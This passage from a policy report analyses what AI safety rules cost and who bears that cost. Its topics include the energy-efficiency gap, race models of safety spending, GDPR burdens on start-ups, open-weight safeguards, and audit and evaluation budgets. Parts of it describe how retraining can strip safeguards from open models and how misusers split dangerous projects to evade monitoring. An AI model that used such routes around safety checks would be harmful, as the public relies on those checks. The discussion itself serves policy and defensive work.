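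The second comparison shows that without a law, companies will adopt human feedback but will have a $2 million incentive to leave out the part that makes the model harmless. An adviser who hears that a method pays for itself should therefore ask which version of it is most profitable.

### Savings that households and factories leave untaken

If a method pays for itself, companies should adopt it without a law. If they don't, perhaps it has a net cost for them. Economists have tested this reasoning on insulation, motors and other equipment that saves energy. They use the term "energy-efficiency gap" for the difference between the energy savings that look profitable and the savings people actually make.

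The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2009 that the United States could cut its energy use outside transport by 23% by 2020, saving $1.2 trillion for an investment of $520 billion. Allcott and Greenstone (2012), in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, concluded that the profitable savings going unused were much smaller, pointing to costs that engineers' estimates leave out. Small and medium-sized companies that received free energy audits from the US government turned down nearly half of the investments that the auditors expected to pay back quickly. They said that they had no staff to do the work, or that it would disrupt employees or might cause trouble with equipment.

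Electricity companies' energy-saving programs had similar results. Saving a kilowatt-hour cost between 8.5 and 10.4 cents, depending on the interest rate and including customers' own costs, when electricity cost 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The programs roughly broke even and reduced national demand by only 1–2%.

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) later tested the forecasts directly, in a trial of a federal program that insulates poor households' homes and replaces their furnaces. The work was worth about $5,150 per home and was free to the household. The researchers picked a quarter of about 30,000 eligible Michigan households at random and encouraged them to apply, with almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. Participation rose from less than 1% to about 6%.

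The program paid only for improvements that engineers expected to be worthwhile, but the homes saved only about 30% of the energy forecast, and the work cost about twice what it saved. Even counting the benefits of less pollution, the return was −7.8% a year. Most households had passed up improvements that would have lost them money if they had paid for the work themselves. But the program offered the work for free, which suggests that the time and trouble of applying also put them off.

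Companies sometimes pass up savings. In a trial reported in *When “Low-Hanging Fruit” Are Beyond Reach*, Karplus and Zhang (2022) gave small and medium-sized metalworking companies in China tailored advice on saving energy. Well-managed companies were more likely to follow it, but the advice lowered the price paid per unit of electricity most at poorly managed ones, because their managers had chosen the wrong transformer settings. Carnegie Mellon University, where Karplus works, warns that such audits may not cut energy use unless they come with clear targets, since a company can follow the advice that lowers its bill and ignore the rest.

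The size of the gap is still in dispute. *Is There an Efficiency Gap?*, a reply from ACEEE, an American group that promotes energy efficiency, argues that a broader look at the data does not support the claim that the gap is small. Experiments that rely only on forecasts cannot settle the question. *Is There An Energy-Efficiency Gap?* (Ryan 2015) studied energy audits in a randomized trial in Indian factories. The audits projected savings of 10% of energy bills from small investments, but the Michigan results show that projected savings can be far from actual savings.

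Frontier developers employ many engineers and watch their costs closely, so they resemble the well-managed companies. If all of them ignore a safety method that supposedly pays for itself, the most likely explanation is a drawback that its supporters have missed, such as a later launch or answers that users like less. A law requiring the method would then burden companies, and they would fight it as they would any other burden. If the leaders use the method and a smaller company doesn't, poor management or lack of information is a more plausible explanation. Companies also have a reason to keep profitable methods secret, so a funder may get the method to the smaller company more cheaply by publishing working code than by lobbying for a law.

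### When savings go into speed

A company can also spend what it saves on more of the risky activity. *Powering households and industrial growth*, from the field-trial research network J-PAL, describes a study in which companies learned to produce more with each unit of energy and then used more electricity overall. An AI developer that finds a cheaper way to make its model safe could similarly use the savings to build a more powerful model.

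Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Each company buys computing and divides it between safety and performance. Its performance is

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

and its safety is

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly performance and safety grow with it. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A low or negative θ describes a market in which only safe products sell well, which is what supporters of negative-cost methods hope for.

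The number *s* is the odds that a company does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize unless a disaster happens, in which case every company suffers a loss.

Jensen and colleagues found that when companies are identical, cheaper computing makes the outcome safer only if θ is less than α/β. If a company doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% when θ is 1.5. In the second case, the more powerful model creates new risks faster than the extra safety work removes them.

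Their result is about the price of computing, which companies use for both purposes. A cheaper safety method is closer to a rise in *A*, because each unit of safety spending then achieves more. Jensen and colleagues did not study a rise in *A*, but their equations can be solved for it. The table assumes two identical companies that can each cause a disaster, with *B* at 1 and θ, α and β at 0.5. A disaster costs each company half the value of the prize, and a unit of computing costs 1% of that value.

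| Illustration for two identical companies | Safety spending by each (units) | Performance spending by each (units) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4.1 | 8.1 | 19% |
| Method three times as productive, no law | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10% |
| Same method, law keeps safety spending at the old level | 4.1 | 10.7 | 7.5% |

Without a law, the better method nearly halves the risk. But the companies cut their safety spending by 44% and spend 25% more on performance, which cancels part of the benefit. A law that stopped them from cutting safety spending would lower the risk further. A cheaper method can therefore make a law more useful, although the companies would object to losing the savings.

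The loss can be larger under other assumptions. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. This is most likely when companies are already fairly careful, because they can take more risk in exchange for performance. Companies that already push performance as far as they can cannot make that trade, so a better method makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a breakthrough would leave the world worse off.

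In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The number of companies may also affect behavior in a race, since *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model in which splitting the industry among more companies moves resources towards speed.

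Jensen and colleagues also asked which company a funder should help. If any company can cause a disaster and θ is low, cheaper computing for the weaker company improves safety more than the same help for the leader. If θ is high, helping the weaker company narrows the gap between the rivals, and both cut corners on safety. Spreading a method to weaker companies is therefore safest when the method is easy to combine with better performance, as negative-cost methods are supposed to be. A modest subsidy for a company that is only slightly more careful than its rival can reduce overall safety, because the rival takes more risks to keep up.

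Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove them. Nobody knows the real value of θ, but the team's practical advice depends less on it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the authors, suggests that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply changing prices.

### What a law could still add

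A law can apply to companies that would not adopt a method voluntarily. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, another forum post, argues that cautious developers use safety research while reckless ones may reject even convincing results for financial reasons. If so, the companies that most need a safety method are the last to adopt it.

A law can also stop a company from dropping a method that no longer pays for itself. A safeguard may pay for itself while customers are comparing chatbots on reliability, but not after a rival releases a faster model. California's SB 53 partly serves this purpose by turning existing voluntary commitments into legal duties.

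A law requiring the method is worth its compliance costs only if companies are likely enough to go without the method otherwise. Suppose that a developer without it has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, that the method reduces this expected damage by 80%, and that proving compliance costs each developer $3 million a year. The method then prevents an average of $80 million of damage a year at a developer that would not otherwise use it, so the law is worth having if the chance that a given developer would go without the method is more than 3.75%.

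A law can also give a regulator or auditor the right to inspect a company's safeguards, whereas under a voluntary promise the company can describe them itself. The drafters have to choose a duty that inspectors can verify. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that whether a demand is politically feasible depends on its cost to developers, how easy it is to explain and verify, and which groups happen to support it. Because legislators must pick safety measures in advance and lobbyists may change them, Redwood favors techniques that still work when the company applying them is not sincerely trying.

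A duty to "train on human feedback" would fail that test, because a company could meet it by rewarding only helpfulness. A limit on the share of harmful requests a model answers would be better, if regulators keep the test requests secret.

A duty to spend a fixed share of computing on safety would have a similar weakness. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that has to set such a share before it knows how well safety research works. In the model, committing early does little harm unless the safety work also makes models more capable, as negative-cost methods do. Gan also notes that inspectors would find it harder to separate safety research from capability research than to measure total computing. A reader of AE Studio's post raised the same problem with subsidies, which companies could claim for ordinary product work.

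Finally, a law can set a minimum that legislators raise later. Illinois did this by adding audits to duties California had already imposed.

### Whether an easy law uses up political attention

A rule that requires what companies already do is easy to pass, but it may reduce the demand for a stronger one. Legislators can say they have dealt with AI, and voters may believe them. Advocates who want a binding limit on the most capable systems also have limited time, which they could spend on that limit instead. Companies might weaken their published safety plans too, because a promise is riskier to make once it is legally enforceable.

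People who favor modest laws reply that such laws create the tools a stricter law needs. A regulator has to know which companies train frontier models before it can restrict them. Incident reports and whistleblower protections can reveal dangerous behavior, which may change opinion more than any argument. Advocates also lose little by endorsing a modest bill if no stronger bill is competing with it.

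The evidence is mixed on which effect is larger. Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues pooled these experiments in 1983 and found a weak effect, and some studies found the opposite. Legislatures may behave differently. Illinois passed its stronger law less than a year after California passed SB 53, so SB 53 at least did not prevent it. But years of voluntary DNA screening had not led to a US law requiring it by mid-2026.

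A law that is easy to comply with does the most damage if it also pre-empts stronger laws. A federal act that required only published safety plans and barred the states from asking for more would cancel the Illinois audits, and companies would have good reason to support it. An adviser can limit this risk by drafting the law to include a review date, let the regulator raise the standard, and leave states free to go further. A law that only requires what companies already do may be worse than no law if its sponsors refuse all three provisions.

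## Working out who bears the cost: start-ups and open-weight developers

A rule that costs an industry little overall can still ruin some of its companies. Part of the cost of complying is fixed, because a small company needs about as long to write a safety plan as a large one. Some safety methods also work only on the developer's own servers, so a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot use them. An adviser needs to know more than the average cost to predict which companies will oppose a bill and why.

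### One fixed cost, three companies

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the EU's privacy law at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. Suppose an AI rule costs every company $1.7 million a year, and each company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit.

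| Yearly revenue | Fixed cost as a share of revenue | Fixed cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 34% | 340% |
| $50 million | 3.4% | 34% |
| $500 million | 0.34% | 3.4% |

Together the three companies pay 0.9% of their revenue, which sounds bearable. The smallest would have to raise money, charge more or close.

Judging by the $70 million figure, large companies do pay more in practice. But if a company with 1,000 times the revenue of a smaller one pays 41 times as much, the smaller company still spends a share of its revenue about 24 times as large.

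Now suppose the rule also requires a filter, and each company spends a fifth of its revenue on the computing used to answer users. A filter that adds 24% to the computing bill then costs 4.8% of revenue, and one that adds 1% costs 0.2%.

| Yearly revenue | Fixed cost and 24% filter | Fixed cost and 1% filter | Half the fixed cost and 24% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 38.8% | 34.2% | 21.8% |
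| $50 million | 8.2% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| $500 million | 5.1% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The cheaper filter saves each company 4.6% of its revenue, which removes about 90% of the largest company's burden but only 12% of the smallest's. As a result, the smallest company's burden rises from 7.5 times the largest's to more than 60 times. Halving the fixed cost instead narrows the gap, because it saves the smallest company 17% of its revenue and the largest almost nothing.

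These figures exclude engineers' pay, another fixed cost, so a small company gains much more from a filter someone else has published than from one that runs faster.

### What happened under the GDPR

The best evidence on uneven burdens comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies of almost every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

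Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud provider's records on about 37,000 companies. They compared companies that used only European data centers with American companies in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud computing before the law. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored about 26% less data and used about 15% less computing than expected based on the American companies.

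The team then estimated what rise in the price of data would have caused the same change. The average was 22%, but it was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of companies and 14% for the largest fifth. The effect on total costs was much smaller because companies spend far more on other things. Software companies' production costs rose by about 0.6%, and manufacturers' by less than 0.1%.

These estimates cover only costs that grow with the amount of data. They omit fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer, which weigh more on small companies, so the full burden was probably more uneven than estimated. They also omit multinational companies.

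Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for European start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old. It was largest in the first six months, so part of it may have been a temporary shock.

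The researchers suggest that cost put investors off, and so did uncertainty about whether authorities in different countries would enforce the law the same way. Cheaper compliance methods would not have removed that uncertainty, but clear guidance might have.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by 47%. They attributed both changes to the law.

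Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed this. Google had begun clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. On one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which serves the same European users, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and judged that the dates did not match, but the Oxford researchers argue that Janßen's team missed the clean-up.

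The Oxford objection is strong enough that nobody should quote the one-third figure as the effect of the law. In a survey by Janßen and colleagues, which does not depend on the store's totals, one in seven of 650 German app developers said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching one. So some apps did disappear because of the GDPR, but probably far fewer than a third.

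Studies of profits also find that small companies suffered more, but estimates of the size of the effect vary. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found that profit margins grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less at data-intensive European companies than at American ones, and that small and medium-sized companies did worst. A 2022 draft of *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* reported that profits fell by 8% across all exposed companies. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones saw little effect. The published version, by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2024), reports a fall of 2.1% for technology companies.

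The direction of these findings is more reliable than any single number. They also concern a law that made few exceptions for small companies. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt companies by size where they can, and American legislators have included such exemptions in their AI laws.

### Revenue and computing thresholds

California's SB 53 at first classified developers only by how much computing power they used for training. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

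By the earlier estimate, a company starting from nothing would spend about $2.8 million a year on the five duties that SB 315 shares with California's law. That is 2.8% of a $100 million revenue and 0.6% of a $500 million one. The higher threshold therefore exempted companies that could have afforded these duties.

A developer below the revenue threshold still has duties if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Legislature, it must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments.

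Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because investors can pay for a powerful model before a company sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product. SB 53's heavier duties also depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could release its most capable model months before they apply.

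The computing threshold misses capable models that need less training. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and stay far below 10²⁶ operations. But the threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, and only legislators can change it. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports a projection that about 30 models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

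A company near a revenue threshold has a reason to stay below it. Crossing SB 315's threshold would cost a company that had done none of the required work about $6 million a year. If the company keeps 20% of extra revenue as profit, it would make more profit at $499 million in revenue than at any higher revenue up to about $529 million. It could stay below the threshold by delaying signing contracts until January. Splitting itself into two affiliated companies would not work under the California law, which adds up the revenue of affiliates.

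Legislators could reduce this incentive by phasing in the duties, for instance by requiring the audit every three years from $500 million and every year from $1 billion. Few AI companies would spend long near the threshold anyway, since the successful ones grow quickly.

### Lighter duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act relies more on reduced duties than on exemptions. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model usually counts as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Most duties for these models concern documentation. Heavier duties, such as running evaluations and securing the model against theft, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

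A developer that publishes its model under a free and open license can skip some of the documentation. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer loses this exemption if the model has systemic risk or if the developer makes money from it. Charging commercial users for a license counts as making money, and so does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security.

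This exemption helps volunteers and universities but can put start-ups at a disadvantage. A small company that depends on license fees for its model does not qualify, while a large one that earns its money from advertising can give a similar model away and keep the exemption.

The 2026 revision of the EU AI Act created a class of "small mid-cap" companies, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses. They have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They now get several of the concessions given to smaller companies, including lower caps on fines and priority access to sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

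These companies can also use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside certifiers must accept. The form saves work without weakening the rule only if inspectors learn as much from it as from the longer version. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tries to prevent such weakening by requiring small companies to keep the same rigor and level of protection in their quality management.

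Most of this relief is for "high-risk" systems. The revision did not change Articles 51 to 55, which cover general-purpose models. A start-up that trains a model with systemic risk therefore got no relief from its most expensive duties. The revision also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product, partly because technical standards were late. The postponement lowers costs for companies of all sizes by delaying the protection.

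### Shared public tools

A government can also lower the fixed cost by paying once for something that many companies need. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. The law requires a consortium to send legislators a plan for the cluster by January 2027, but it sets up the consortium only if the legislature provides the money.

Cheaper computing would help a start-up run the same tests as a large company, but the start-up would still have to pay staff to design the tests and a lawyer to interpret the law. It may save more from a shared set of tests, a template safety plan that it can adapt, and a free filter with working code. Shared tools do not exempt any companies from the rules or give them a reason to stay small. However, an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared filter can exploit it everywhere the filter is used.

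### Safeguards that depend on hosting

Open-weight developers have a separate problem, because publishing a model gives up control over how people run it. Many of the safeguards that have become cheap need that control:

- **Screening.** Someone who downloads the model decides whether to run a classifier or a probe alongside it.
- **Monitoring.** A company that hosts its model can look for patterns across many conversations, such as someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. An open-weight developer never sees the conversations.
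- **Account bans.** A downloaded model has no accounts to close, and the developer cannot withdraw it or force users to install a corrected version.

Cutting a classifier's compute overhead from 24% to 1% saves an open-weight developer nothing on the copies of its model that other people run. If a law required every request to pass through a filter, the developer would have to stop publishing its model, however little compute the filter used.

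Many people, though, use open models through a cloud company, which can run a filter for them. Meta publishes a classifier, Llama Guard, that anyone can run alongside its models. Such a filter reduces accidental harm and casual misuse, and a law could require commercial hosts to use one. But a determined person can still run a private copy without the filter.

The 2026 EU revision includes a rule that takes this difference into account. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended that use, or could foresee it and lacked adequate safeguards. The safeguards have to be reasonable for the system. If the provider keeps control of the system, they can include following up reports of misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the correction expected of the provider depends on how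 it released the system, including whether the release was open. The safeguards only have to protect against misuse that requires no "significant technical modification".

This wording lets open developers comply, but it relies on the separate ban on using such systems for these purposes to deal with the most skilled misusers. That may be sensible for abusive images, where preventing most cases is valuable. It is much harder to defend for biological weapons, where one skilled misuser could cause a catastrophe.

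### Safeguards that remain after release

Three kinds of protection can survive publication, because the developer applies them before anyone downloads the model.

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data is cheap and has the best evidence behind it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much later retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training. A company that builds on somebody else's filtered model gets the protection for free. But the tests used small models, and a model that can search the web might find the missing information there.

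Developers can also train a finished model to resist alteration, so that further training does not easily restore what they removed. Early results looked promising, but Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two leading methods and found that small changes to the test could make the protection disappear (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They warned that such tests easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Legislators should not yet assume that companies have a reliable way to make models resist alteration.

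A newer approach resists retraining better but is expensive. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first trained a model to suppress certain knowledge, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate its answers. The copy learned the behavior without the suppressed knowledge. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as perfect data filtering did, but it used 60–80% of the computing needed to train a new model from scratch. The tests used simple language and arithmetic tasks, so the result may not hold for a large model's knowledge of biology. Even if it does, filtering the data before training would still cost far less.

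The last protection is staged release. A developer gives access to a few testers, then perhaps offers the model on its own servers, and publishes the weights only if the tests find no serious danger. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level OpenAI's safety policy classes as high risk. The researchers also found that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models.

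This kind of test addresses the right question, which is what the model could do in someone else's hands. The developer can use the result to decide whether to publish, but the test does not make the model safer, so a model that fails may have to stay private. The result can also go out of date as people find better ways to improve the model after its release, and by then the developer cannot take it back.

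### Duties on people who modify a model

An open model can also become more dangerous through the work of someone other than its developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that this can happen by accident, for instance when a company improves a model's skills for a legitimate purpose and the same skills help with an attack. They consider three options:

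1. Put duties on the people who modify models, such as testing for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.
2. Require the original developer to limit the risk from modifications.
3. Add no new rules, but publish guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

Modifiers are too numerous and varied, from hobbyists to large companies, for a single set of duties to suit them all, and many know too little about the original model to test it properly. The original developer has more money and information but cannot foresee every change. Duties might also make it so restrictive that useful modifications stop. Williams and colleagues expect duties on the original developer to be necessary. They also recommend voluntary guidance, with targeted duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

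If legislators choose the second option and put the whole duty on the original developer of an open-weight model, they are in effect requiring safeguards that keep working after release. Researchers have only partly developed methods for this.

The European Commission chose a narrow version of the first option. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects few current modifications to pass this threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

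This threshold spares nearly every start-up that adapts an existing model, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of the danger. A third of 10²⁶ operations is about 1,000 times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train an entire model, while Huang and colleagues needed only minutes of training to change how safely a reasoning model behaved. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying below the threshold.

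SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, so it doesn't cover someone who adds a little training to a published model. SB 1047 would have been broader, covering modifications that cost $10 million or more.

A better threshold would depend on what the person modifying the model did. A legislator could require anyone who offers a modified model to the public to rerun a short set of safety tests if the original exceeded the computing threshold, and could exempt private research. Developers could afford this only if the tests were free and took hours instead of weeks, so cheaper methods could make a fairer rule possible.

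### Which savings reach small and open developers

The main ways of making safety cheaper would help three kinds of company very differently.

| What gets cheaper | Large company that hosts its model | Small company that hosts its model | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a classifier or probe | Large saving | Small saving next to its fixed costs | None on copies that others run |
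| Building a filter, through published code | Small saving | Large saving | Useful to commercial hosts of its model |
| Filtering training data, through shared tools | Small saving | Large saving if it trains its own models | Saving, and protection that lasts after release |
| Training that resists alteration | Little use | Little use | Most valuable of all, if it works |
| Testing a model before release | Small saving | Large saving | Large saving and a shorter delay |
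| Writing plans and reports, through templates | Almost none | Large saving | Large saving if it is small |

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz complained on behalf of start-ups that only large companies can afford to comply with AI regulation. Shared code, tests and templates would help address this complaint. Thresholds already deal with much of it for the smallest companies, so the shared tools matter most to companies about to cross a threshold and to legislators who want to lower one.

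Making classifiers and monitoring cheaper still has value, because most people use hosted models. But if a law required these methods, making them cheaper would widen the gap between hosted and open developers. If Kennard's model of the climate bill applies here, large hosted developers might back a screening requirement that takes up 1% of their computing and stops rivals from publishing models. Open developers would then oppose it as strongly as they could, and further improvements in classifiers would not change their minds.

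Drafters can avoid part of this conflict by requiring a result instead of a method, such as a limit on how much a released model helps someone make a pathogen. An open-weight developer could then comply by filtering its training data, while a company that hosts its model could use a classifier. The limit would also have to hold after a set amount of retraining, because open models differ mainly in that anyone can retrain them. If filtering proves too weak at the largest scale, the most capable open models would exceed the limit however much their developers spent. The legislature would then have to decide whether the benefits of publishing them are worth the risk.

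## Paying for evaluations and audits so that rules can be enforced

The last step in the argument for cheaper methods is enforcement. A limit on how much a released model may help someone make a pathogen can be enforced on developers only if someone can measure that help and someone pays for the measurement.

### Four separate costs

Checking a model means building a test, running it, getting access to the model and the company's records, and paying experts to interpret the results. Most published prices are for running tests, and those prices are low.

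Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analyzed most of the same benchmarks and found that running one agent on all of them costs a median of about $800. A single software-repair task cost between 8 cents and $32, and one pass through the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost up to $2,829.

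The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The test is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that it finished, at a median of $429.

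If five people built the network over the five months, their time would cost about $830,000 at the $400,000 per person-year assumed earlier. That is more than 100 times the roughly $6,700 cost of the 23 successful runs.

Tests of this kind also become less useful as models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed an easier simulated attack in April, and by December two models had beaten the institute's hardest network. The institute's chief executive had expected that network to remain unbeaten for much longer. Once every leading model can break in, the test no longer shows which is stronger, and the institute has to build another.

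The cost of checking one model is therefore

*B* / *m* + *R* + *A* + *E*

where *B* is the cost of building the test, *m* is the number of models it can usefully test, *R* is the cost of running it, *A* is the cost of access and *E* is the experts' time. With *B* at $830,000, building adds $41,500 per model if the test lasts for 20 models and $415,000 if it lasts for two.

Access has no published price because evaluators and companies negotiate it in private contracts. To give outsiders more access than customers have, a company has to prepare documents, make staff available for interviews and protect its secrets. The estimate for this work in the SB 315 example was two person-years, or $800,000 a year.

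Expert time is expensive too. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's rebuilt classifiers. At $200 an hour, or $400,000 a year, that time would cost $340,000. Halving those hours would save $170,000, while halving the computing bill for the Zero Energy runs would save about $3,400.

### What public bodies can spend

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on checking the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies that build it. The non-profit METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, has 15 to 20. Governments employ many of the rest.

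| Public body | Resources | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Much less than the UK institute; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Tests models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned in 2024, including lawyers and administrators | Can demand access and seek fines under the AI Act |

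In 2025 the European Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help its AI office assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied in two years. If the institute spent £66 million in each of those years, the full cost of a check was at most roughly £4.4 million per system. The true figure is lower, because the same budget pays for research and grants, but it is still likely to be thousands of times the cost of a single run.

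The body with the most money for testing cannot impose penalties, so it can share its findings with the public or a regulator only as far as its agreements with companies allow. The EU office can act on its findings by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Legislators who do not want to build a large public laboratory can rely on private auditors instead. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) argued that third-party audits under government oversight let a state verify companies' claims without hiring many more staff. Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models, and that private auditing stops one institution from holding all the power over AI. They still want the government to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, which would require enough expertise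 to recognise a bad audit.

### Who must hire an auditor

Under the Illinois act, large frontier developers must pay a private auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, if that is later. The auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, in the words of the law firm Latham & Watkins, and assesses its internal controls, the procedures it uses to ensure compliance. The company may have no other financial tie to the auditor, and the fee may not depend on the result, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

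*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor only compares the company's conduct with its own published framework, without judging whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that promises little is therefore easy to audit and can easily pass. Some existing frameworks contain promises that nobody could check, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice.

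The audits that legislators dropped from California's SB 53 would have started in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had chosen that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow to meet demand.

In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations unless they can't find qualified evaluators. This exception matters because there are so few of them.

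### The objection that auditors have no standards

Other industry groups shared TechNet's objection to the Illinois audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that nobody certifies, licenses or oversees AI auditors. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote that there were too few qualified auditors to hire. NetChoice (2026) pointed out that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million under a duty with no established method. State Senator John Curran, a Republican, worried that the bill would let "my next-door neighbor" do the audits.

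Legislators partly addressed this in May 2026 with amendments that defined who may audit and what the audit must include, and that moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, according to the news group CNHI. The act now requires auditors to have proven competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the industry's objection weak, partly because the delay until 2028 gives companies and auditors time to prepare. But the California committee had thought the industry needed more than four years.

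The objection is strongest where the auditor has to use judgment. Even without agreement on which tests are best, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its records and reported incidents on time. It is much harder to decide whether a company that ran seven of ten promised tests has "substantially complied", and two auditors could reach different answers. Illinois's emergency management agency could reduce such disagreement by publishing guidance, as the NYU center suggests.

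### Who is writing the standards

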